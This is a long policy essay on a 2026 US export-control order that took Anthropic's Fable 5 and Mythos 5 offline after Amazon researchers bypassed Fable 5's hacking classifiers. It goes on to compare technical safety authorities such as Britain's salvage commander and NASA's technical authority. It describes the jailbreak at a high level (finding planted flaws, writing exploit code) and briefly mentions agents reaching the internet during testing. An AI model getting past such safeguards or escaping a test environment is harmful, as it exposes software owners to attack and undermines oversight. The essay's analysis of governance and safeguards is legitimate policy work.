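On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to the company's best hacking model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked most requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safety of the public release therefore depended on its safeguards.

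Anthropic made the decision to release. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. The company expected people to find narrower ones and kept customer data for 30 days so it could investigate them.

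It is unclear whether officials approved the release or merely let it happen. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested and approved Fable 5. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made the weaker claim that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected.

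Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations to use the earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecoms firm promptly when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

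### Amazon's warning

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way past its safeguards. They used software with flaws that were already known or deliberately planted. The model identified several of these flaws and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the findings.

The government learned of the report on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned its finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

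Amazon's warning is more credible because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to keep quiet. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes a stronger claim, that five other companies also found a workaround. Neither outlet names the companies or describes their evidence, so readers cannot tell whether the companies had confirmed Amazon's result or only heard about it.

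### Friday 12 June

Accounts differ on when the talks with Anthropic began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model. Sources close to Anthropic say the first call came at 1 p.m., when officials demanded that both models be taken offline within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat" and gave no details.

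The deadline passed at 2:30. Amodei spoke to senior officials several times that day and argued that the flaw was narrow, according to Fortune (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline. The 90-minute deadline came from the earlier call, and the letter took effect immediately, although Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

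Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named a type of harm that the export rules cover but apparently gave no facts showing that these models were likely to cause it.

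The order may have had other reasons. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes it to concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic told reporters that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Amazon's finding also does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since vetted partners who already have a less restricted version gain little from a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. Or they may have worried about who the partners were, in which case the jailbreak was partly an opportunity to impose controls that the NSA already wanted.

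Lutnick signed the letter, but the decision seems to have been made above his level. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials decided to cut off access after contact with Jassy, and that President Trump approved the decision.

### Why every customer lost access

Because of the deemed-export rule, Anthropic had to block a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto, along with its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and a mistake could bring criminal penalties. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed available.

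Officials could have foreseen this if they had asked how Anthropic's accounts worked, and perhaps they did foresee it. An official who wanted a complete shutdown but could use only an export law would have written much the same letter. With several days' notice, Anthropic might have been able to verify some American organisations and keep serving them, though those customers would still have had to separate out their own foreign staff.

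A narrower order was also possible in principle. When Anthropic eventually repaired Fable 5, it sent blocked hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and left the rest of the service running. Fable 5's classifiers already had a wide safety margin and blocked many requests that were probably harmless. It is not known whether Anthropic could have widened that margin further on Friday evening as a crude temporary measure. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either side proposed it.

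### Who checked the evidence

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified about the order to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. He would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks".

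When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He did not say whether CAISI had assessed this case before the letter went out. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was "only peripherally involved" in the decision, which could mean anything from giving a quick opinion by telephone to receiving a copy of the letter. If CAISI had reproduced the jailbreak and found it dangerous, Kessler had an obvious opportunity to say so at the hearing, although some of the evidence may be classified.

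CAISI became involved soon afterwards. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington the following week, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Its researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and the repaired ones. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. That suggests a test on Friday might have changed the discussion, though it does not prove that the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

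### Two accounts of the talks

Most of the administration's case comes from unnamed officials, and much of Anthropic's comes from unnamed people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the government asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
| How the company responded | It dismissed the problem as isolated and would not act | It never refused to fix anything |
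| Whether its leaders were available | Staff said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| What the flaw did | It opened up the full hacking ability of the stronger model | It gave users nothing that weaker models could not |

Officials are right on the main point, that Anthropic would not withdraw the model voluntarily. In its statement that evening, the company rejected a narrow jailbreak as a reason to recall a commercial product and said the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or take the model down. If Amodei had said that the flaw needed no urgent repair, that could easily have sounded like a refusal to repair it.

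But the request was less reasonable than officials suggest. Anthropic later fixed the flaw by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, as part of more than two weeks of work with the government. Nobody could have done that in 90 minutes, so an offer to "fix or withdraw" by mid-afternoon was in practice a demand to withdraw. Officials could reasonably have asked Anthropic to start a repair immediately and restrict hacking requests in the meantime.

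Anthropic's complaint about disclosure also needs qualifying, because the company knew about the finding. It wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but in the same statement it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It had heard about the flaw from Amazon and had shown the research to at least one outside expert, apparently before the order. Officials should still have told Anthropic exactly what they were worried about, because the company could not respond to evidence it had to guess at.

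Anthropic's description of the flaw also changed. On 12 June it said a demonstration had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged that the model had also produced code for exploiting one of them. The first statement would have been more candid if it had mentioned the working exploit code, which sounds more alarming than a list of bugs. The company had filed confidentially to go public and had good reason to make the problem sound small.

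### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security executives and researchers published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, while SC Media counted more than 100, probably because more people had signed by then. The signatories argued that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese open-source model Kimi as having similar abilities. They also argued that the jailbreak had only made the model help review code for security, which defenders need to do constantly.

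Most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's research. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, had read it because Anthropic sent it to her. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who had, and that colleagues signed the letter without having read the research. They could judge how a shutdown would harm defenders, but had to rely on others to know what the flaw did.

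Moussouris is unusually well qualified to assess the order. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and helped renegotiate an international export-control agreement whose wording had accidentally covered defensive security work. She called the order hasty and misguided, and predicted that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. She was at least partly right, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

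The government had less public support from specialists. The reports by Axios, Fortune, Fox Business and Reuters name no outside security expert who defended the order. Officials did have the NSA's view and the private concerns of Amazon and the other companies that called. They could also quote Anthropic, which had long said that the unrestricted model was too dangerous for general release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that reasoning, any way past Fable 5's safeguards was alarming, even if the first demonstration was trivial.

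### Partial restoration and settlement

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists doubt that any current model can have such safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background.

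On Friday 26 June Lutnick let "trusted partners", more than 100 American institutions, use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained blocked. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and cited "significant progress" in the talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had also evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong users. So officials first restored the version with fewer safeguards, to organisations they had approved. That is easier to explain if their main concern was who had access than if it was one bypass in the public version.

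Fable 5 took longer because more agencies were involved. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that several agencies considered the model safe, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. According to Kessler, the order had not needed other departments' approval. If both accounts are right, one department could impose the restriction, but several had to agree before it could end. An emergency power that works this way will tend to keep models offline longer than the evidence warrants.

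Lutnick withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. News reports variously describe the episode as lasting two and a half weeks, 18 days or about three weeks, partly because some count to the withdrawal and others to the models' return. In the withdrawal letter, addressed to Brown, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
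- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public. The company has separately announced that it will give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, supply computing power for joint research and report significant jailbreaks quickly.

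Lutnick wrote on X that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", and that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The new classifier dealt with one technique, while the commitments gave the government a more lasting benefit by providing an early look at future models. Anthropic also now knew what could happen if its relationship with the government went wrong.

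The executive order of 2 June called pre-release review voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's comment that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the review. A request backed by that warning is much closer to a direction than the word "voluntary" suggests.

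### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while the models were still offline. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked who had done the technical evaluation, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the flaw. They requested answers by 26 June. In testimony three weeks after that deadline, Kessler addressed the first question only in general terms.

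On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to Lutnick, Bessent and four other senior officials. In the text released by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but objected that nobody could predict when it would act again. They asked what chance a company would have to present technical evidence, who would decide, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials would record changes a developer made to a model under threat of export controls, which matters because such changes may leave no formal order to challenge.

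The senators warned that sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order. That rise is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost its main software overnight has an obvious reason to keep a second supplier. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days. It is not clear whether they received one.

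### How much did the flaw add?

Moussouris denied that Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard, although Anthropic accepted on 30 June that they had. The more important disagreement was about what an attacker would gain from the same technique.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. At least eight models could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The flaw therefore gave attackers essentially no extra help on those tasks. After Fable 5 was shut down, they could still get the same help from several other models, including an open-source one that no American order could recall.

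Those results come from tasks that even a small model can do, which are too easy to show what else a stronger model could do. The serious concern was that the same technique would also make Fable 5 perform the harder attacks that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Anthropic maintains that it would not, because the technique only worked on a kind of low-risk request that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. The company is well placed to know, but its published results cover only the tasks in Amazon's report.

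To find out, an evaluator would choose attacks that Mythos 5 can carry out and weaker models cannot, then test whether the technique gets Fable 5 to carry them out. If it did, anyone with an account could have had abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, and a temporary restriction would have been justified even without a known victim. If it failed repeatedly, the order mostly took a useful tool away from defenders.

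Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on this "capability gain". Its other three criteria are how many kinds of attack a technique helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could discover it. Anthropic has an interest in the capability gain criterion because its own case looks strong on it. The criterion is still sound, because an order can't prevent harm that attackers could have done anyway.

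Officials could at least have asked for an independent version of the simple comparison before Lutnick signed. They had known about the flaw since Thursday, and the department that sent the letter has its own testing centre. The harder tests might have taken days, but the comparison should have been quicker, and Anthropic had a first result by the evening of the order.

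## Technical safety authorities: advice, veto and command

A technical safety authority's role in an emergency can be *advice*, *veto* or *command*. CAISI could only advise. Even if it had run that comparison on the Friday afternoon and found that the flaw gave attackers nothing new, Lutnick could have signed the letter, because no law required him to consult the centre or follow its advice. Congress could give the centre a veto by forbidding such an order without its agreement, or give it command by putting one of its engineers in charge of the whole response.

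An advisory authority is responsible only for giving honest and competent advice. Someone else makes the decision and is responsible for the result. That person can overrule the advice without any special procedure, so the main protection is a written record that they heard the advice and rejected it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both have advisory roles.

An authority with a veto can block an action by withholding its consent. The Food and Drug Administration has a veto over new medicines. It shares the blame with the manufacturer if it approves a harmful drug, but it alone is responsible if it wrongly rejects a useful one, although the patients who would have benefited may never find out. Overruling a veto requires an appeal to a court or a named superior, or a new law.

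A veto can block an action but cannot make anybody act, so its effect in an emergency depends on which action needs consent. An undecided authority keeps a model off the market if the developer needs its consent to release the model, but leaves the model running if officials need its consent to issue a stop order. In June 2026 the Pentagon and the NSA apparently had something close to a veto over ending the order, and Fable 5 stayed offline while they considered it.

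An authority in command directs the response itself, and others must obey. It is responsible for the orders it gives and for failing to give necessary ones. To overrule it, the government must dismiss the commander or take the decision back. Governments rarely give a specialist official this much power over private companies, but Britain does so when a ship is in trouble.

### The Sea Empress

At about 8 p.m. on 15 February 1996, the tanker *Sea Empress* was entering Milford Haven in south-west Wales with 130,000 tonnes of crude oil when it struck rocks, after the pilot failed to keep it in the deepest part of the channel. According to Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the ship lost about 2,500 tonnes of oil in this first grounding and almost none over the next two days. It ran aground again on the evening of 17 February and lost large quantities of oil as the tide went out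 and left it stranded. By the time salvors towed it clear on 21 February, about 72,000 tonnes had escaped, nearly all of it after the emergency response had begun.

Several parties shared responsibility for that response. The port authority was in charge of the harbour, a government pollution unit had its own national plan, and the ship's operators had hired salvors on a "no cure, no pay" contract. HM Coastguard's *Marking 30 years since the Sea Empress oil spill* notes that nobody had statutory authority to overrule a salvage decision on environmental grounds. All the parties wanted the operation to end quickly and with little damage, but local, regional and national interests competed, and decisions took too long.

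The investigators found that the team ashore had grown too large and had no clear leader, and that its procedures for approving salvage plans could not keep up with events. The pollution unit's overall commander was in Southampton rather than Milford Haven. Salvors had to leave their main task to attend meetings. On the Monday evening, officials gave permission to take the ship out to sea without knowing all the facts. By Tuesday night it was unclear whether the government was about to take over. It never did, though the evidence suggested that someone had used the possibility of a takeover to influence the salvors.

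Poor leadership explains only part of the disaster. The investigators thought the incident escalated mainly because people did not fully understand the tidal streams around the ship. The salvors also lacked suitable tugs, and two large ones under the Coastguard's control set out too late. A single commander might have called those tugs sooner but would have had the same poor information about the tides. The investigators even thought it would have been inappropriate for the government to intervene formally, because reputable salvors were already working hard in difficult conditions.

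### Britain's salvage commander

The government asked Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, to review who should control salvage operations. *The Sea Empress Disaster* (Johnson and Butt, 2006) summarises his conclusions. He found that incidents can escalate too quickly for ministers to take part in operational decisions, and concluded that a representative of the secretary of state should make them. He also proposed a "trigger point", at which the government becomes entitled to give directions. From then on it is responsible for monitoring and controlling the whole operation. This applies even if it issues no orders, because an official who could intervene but lets the salvors carry on has in effect approved their plan.

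The government published the review in March 1999 and appointed the first Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention, or SOSREP, that October. The SOSREP is a civil servant who exercises the secretary of state's legal powers over ships and offshore oil installations. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (2024), the SOSREP can issue binding directions to those handling a damaged ship, and can overrule a harbour master who wants to keep the ship out. Directions should be in writing, but when time is short the SOSREP can give one orally and confirm it later. The SOSREP consults local authorities and environmental bodies as far as practicable but need not take their advice. A separate Environment Group of regulators and specialists advises on pollution and public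 health but cannot issue directions.

Formal commands are only part of the SOSREP's job. Stephan Hennig, who has held the post since 2018, said in an interview for Royal Museums Greenwich that he deals with between 40 and 70 incidents a year. In some of them, a ship's engine has failed and repairs are taking too long. The owners and salvors propose what to do, and Hennig approves the plan or discusses it with them and his technical advisers. His role is therefore usually closer to a veto, though he can still issue commands. If an owner has not hired a salvor, the SOSREP can warn that the government will step in unless the owner appoints one without delay. Companies still do the work, so the state does not need its own salvage fleet.

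### What ministers may do during an operation

Under the 2024 plan, the SOSREP can take urgent decisions "without recourse to higher authority" when they are in the overriding public interest. Departments brief their ministers, who answer questions in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *North Sea Vessel Collision Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the SOSREP had convened a unit to oversee the salvage after two ships collided in March 2025. The transport department team that liaises with ministers takes no part in operational decisions. In a severe incident, the government's central crisis committee can coordinate the wider response. The UK government's September 2014 version of the plan stated outright that the central crisis machinery had no power to interfere with a maritime operation under the SOSREP's control. The 2024 plan omits that sentence but still gives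 the SOSREP the "ultimate and decisive voice" on salvage.

The powers still belong to the secretary of state, who has delegated them. In an interview with IUMI (2025), an association of marine insurers, Hennig said that senior politicians can take the decision back, but only during the incident and not retrospectively. The plan sets out no procedure for doing so. On Hennig's account, a minister cannot leave the SOSREP in charge and then disown a decision that goes wrong. A minister who thinks the SOSREP is about to make a terrible mistake must take over while it can still change the outcome, and then answer for the result.

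In UK P&I Club's *The SOSREP*, a salvage industry representative calls the post "beyond political influence" and considers this essential to its success. That slightly overstates the post's independence, because ministers can take the decision back. But they have to do so openly, and a minister who knows nothing about salvage will usually prefer not to.

The SOSREP has an ordinary place in the civil service. HM Coastguard's *What is the Secretary of State’s Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention?* explains that the holder works for the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, reports to the director of HM Coastguard and the offshore oil regulator, and leads the review of each response. That review is weak accountability, because the SOSREP is judging their own decisions. The independent accident investigators are a better check, and the SOSREP grants them access to the ship under the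 plan as soon as it is safe.

### The beaching of MSC Napoli

On 18 January 2007 the hull of the container ship *MSC Napoli* failed in the English Channel, in waves of up to nine metres. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew members. The ship was carrying about 2,300 containers and 3,800 tonnes of oil. It could not shelter on the French coast because of the wind, so France asked Britain to take it.

The SOSREP, working with the French authorities, decided to have the ship towed to Portland Harbour in Dorset. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency writes that he consulted local authorities and environmental bodies as fully as the time allowed. The weather then worsened and the ship might have sunk on the way, so the SOSREP and the salvors decided to run it aground in Lyme Bay, off a World Heritage coastline, where they could at least reach the oil. The *Napoli* came ashore near the village of Branscombe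 on 20 January, two days after the hull failed.

Hennig later told HM Coastguard that nobody was happy about the decision at the time. The UK government's *Tenth anniversary of the MSC Napoli shipwreck disaster* reports that a later inquiry judged the decision correct because it had almost certainly prevented a catastrophe in the Channel. The decision still did damage. About 302 tonnes of oil escaped, 114 containers went overboard, and crowds came to carry off the cargo, including BMW motorcycles. Salvors needed 924 days to remove the wreck.

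The incident cost more than £120 million. Under the national plan, whoever responds to a spill pays at first and may then claim the money back from those responsible. The *Napoli*'s owners and their insurers eventually paid most of the bill. The ship might never have reached Branscombe without the SOSREP's decision, and the people there had to deal with the oil, the crowds and the blocked lanes. An unelected official had moved harm from one group of people to another, and the main justification was that this made the total harm much smaller.

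Confusion was worst on land, where the SOSREP had no authority over the clean-up. Lloyd's List's *MSC Napoli inquiry chief calls for shoreside Sosrep* reports that an inquiry into the local response recommended putting one person in sole charge on land too. The 2024 plan has not adopted this, and its shoreline coordinating group cannot give orders to its member agencies.

Much of the praise for the SOSREP comes from people who have held the post or work with it. Since 1996 Britain has also stationed powerful tugs around its coast and improved pilot training, so the absence of another spill on that scale is weak evidence that the SOSREP works. The *Napoli* is better evidence, because a committee of local interests would have found it very hard to choose a beach in two days.

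### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

At NASA, by contrast, engineers saw a danger but could not get managers to investigate it. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing, but mission managers turned them down. *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

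The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in August 2003 that managers had in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers could not do so without photographs. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal to request photographs "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to the managers. The Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as individuals. The shuttle programme, which was responsible for schedule and cost, could also waive its own technical requirements and paid for much of the safety work meant to check it.

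The Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would have had a veto but not command, since programme managers would still have run the missions. For *Columbia*, the power to classify anomalies might have mattered most, because it would have made the foam strike harder for managers to dismiss.

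NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers known as technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system or a discipline. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved it into the engineering organisations at its field centres. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety, and for health and medical matters, and it funds them separately from the programmes they check. Placing the authority at the centres keeps it close to people who know the hardware, but makes it less independent than in the Board's design, because a centre whose staff depend on a programme for work has an interest in that programme's success.

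The 2021 edition of NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes also allows an engineer who cannot support a decision to ask for a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and the dispute goes up through the managerial and technical chains together, if necessary to the NASA administrator. A programme manager may go ahead at risk in the meantime but must inform the next level up. If a decision puts lives at risk, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager must formally accept it, and the astronauts or their representatives must consent.

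In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because they were worried about foam on another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that foam damage would threaten the shuttle rather than its crew, who could wait for rescue at the space station. The shuttle flew on 4 July and returned safely. Everyone knew who had objected and who had made the decision, though one safe flight does not show that Griffin was right about the risk.

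### An AI officer on the British model

In the Friday evening case, Congress could give one technical official the powers of a SOSREP. The developer would have to call this officer at the first sign of trouble, as a ship calls the Coastguard when its engine fails. The engineers would propose a fix, perhaps a tighter filter on questions about power grids, and the officer would approve it, ask for something stronger or issue a written direction. The developer would still have to carry out the fix. Once informed, the officer would also be accountable if they did nothing.

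Such an officer would have improved on the process in June 2026. One named person would have had to justify the order, and Anthropic would have known whom to persuade. A technical official would also have been more likely to ask what the flaw added before shutting down two models. Still, the right position does not give someone the necessary knowledge. Surveyors could fill the gap in knowledge about the tides at Milford Haven within months, but it is much harder to find out how a new model will behave when thousands of copies work together.

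An AI officer would also start with little experience. Hennig learns from dozens of incidents a year, and even he worries that experienced people are retiring faster than younger ones can replace them. By the end of June 2026, the US government had withdrawn a frontier model only once. Salvage specialists also work for many different companies, whereas much of the expertise on a frontier model is held within the company that made it. An officer recruited from that company might be too trusting, and one from a competitor might be too distrustful. Officials and developers could gain experience by rehearsing a shutdown, much as Britain runs a simulated pollution incident every 18 months.

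Scale is a further difficulty. A SOSREP's powers end at the edge of British waters, and a wreck usually has an owner and an insurer who can pay for most of the damage. An order to withdraw a widely used model could stop work in thousands of businesses around the world in one evening. If the alarm proved false, those businesses would have no obvious party to claim from. Like the SOSREP at Branscombe, the officer would be deciding who should bear a large loss, but with less prospect of compensation for them.

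### NASA's model inside a developer

NASA's arrangements would be most useful before an emergency. A developer could give its safety engineers a separate budget, require their consent for a release, and make the product team prove that a safeguard works. It could also copy NASA's dissent process. If staff at OpenAI had filed a formal dissent in late May, when a team first saw the agents reaching the internet, somebody senior would have had to decide whether testing should continue.

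The same process could work inside the government. If CAISI's staff thought a proposed stop order had no technical basis, they could record their disagreement and send it to the commerce secretary before the order went out. The secretary could still sign the order, as Griffin did, but would then have to take responsibility for the decision.

NASA's design works less well for disputes between a developer and the government. NASA's administrator can settle any argument inside the agency, but a company and a government department have no common superior except the courts and Congress, which usually move too slowly in an emergency. NASA can also postpone a launch, but vetoing an emergency order cannot delay an attack that has already begun.

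### When the experts disagree

Putting specialists in command works best when they share an aim and broadly agree about how the danger works. Salvors and the SOSREP may argue over where to beach a ship, but they all expect it to sink if it breaks in two. AI specialists may disagree about whether there is a serious danger.

The choice of expert can then decide the result. In the earlier example where an attack would do $100 billion of harm, a full shutdown is better than a partial restriction if the report is more than 22.5% likely to be true. A commander who shared the engineers' estimate of 10% would only restrict the model, while one who shared the officials' estimate of 60% would shut it down. Whoever appointed the commander would in effect make the decision without having to defend it.

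Technical organisations often deal with disagreement by choosing the safer option. In August 2024 NASA's specialists could not agree on whether Boeing's Starliner capsule was safe enough to bring two astronauts home. NASA cited the "lack of expert concurrence" and sent the capsule back empty. It landed safely, and the astronauts returned on another company's spacecraft after nine months in orbit instead of about a week. Everyone could see which option was safer in that case, but it may be less clear with an AI model that can hack. Withdrawing the model might protect a power grid from attackers or deprive its defenders of their best tool, and experts may disagree about which effect is larger.

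Some disputes would remain even if the experts agreed on every probability. Technical skill does not entitle anyone to decide that foreign users should lose access, that a developer should hand over its customers' conversations, or that an army should rely on a model in battle. Feaver's argument for letting elected civilians be wrong applies fully to these decisions.

There is still a good case for giving experts command over short, limited measures that both sides of the argument could accept. An officer could order a filter tightened over a weekend, or a test environment shut down while its agents were attacking someone. These orders are easy to reverse and much less useful if delayed until Monday. An elected leader or politically accountable official should have to sign any order for a full withdrawal, unless an attack is already under way and nothing narrower would stop it. In that case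 the officer could give the order, but it should lapse within a few days unless one of them adopts it.

For a supply order, the technical authority should certify what the model can do and how often it fails, and a civilian leader should decide whether to use it. Giving the authority a veto over military use would let engineers decide questions of war, and giving it command would be worse. The authority should still be able to insist that the civilian leader receive its findings in writing before the model enters service.

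Politicians may handle these decisions badly. They know less than the engineers, they worry about embarrassment, and President Trump reportedly approved the June order on evidence that nobody outside the government has been able to assess fully. These are good reasons to make politicians hear the technical finding before they sign, but not sufficient reasons to transfer the decision to specialists, who have interests and blind spots too. The British arrangement is a reasonable compromise for the first hours. The expert acts, and a minister who disagrees can take over, but has to do so before knowing how things will turn out.

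## The standing of government AI safety bodies

A politician can get an independent technical finding before signing an order only if someone outside the company can produce one. The most likely sources are CAISI in Washington, the AI Security Institute in London, and the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, which has a scientific panel of outside experts to warn it about dangerous models. The table shows their standing in early December 2026.

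| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute sets out its role | No statute; part of the science department | The EU AI Act |
| Leaders' tenure | No protection; an acting director since July 2026 | No protection; an interim director took over in September 2025 | Commission officials run the Office; panel members serve renewable two-year terms |
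| Budget | About $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget; more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand access, backed by fines |
| Freedom to publish | Officials halted its reports in June 2026 | Publishes research and test results, but holds back sensitive details | Can publish, but must protect trade secrets |
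| Right to decide | None | None | The Commission can order restrictions; the panel can only raise an alert |

The EU has by far the strongest formal position, and the British institute seems to have the best record of finding faults. CAISI is the weakest of the three, even though most frontier developers are American and only the US government has forced a frontier model offline.

### CAISI's unsettled year

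The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Lutnick took "safety" out of its name in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the jobs he gave it: testing models for dangerous hacking, biological and chemical capabilities; serving as the industry's main contact in government; and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

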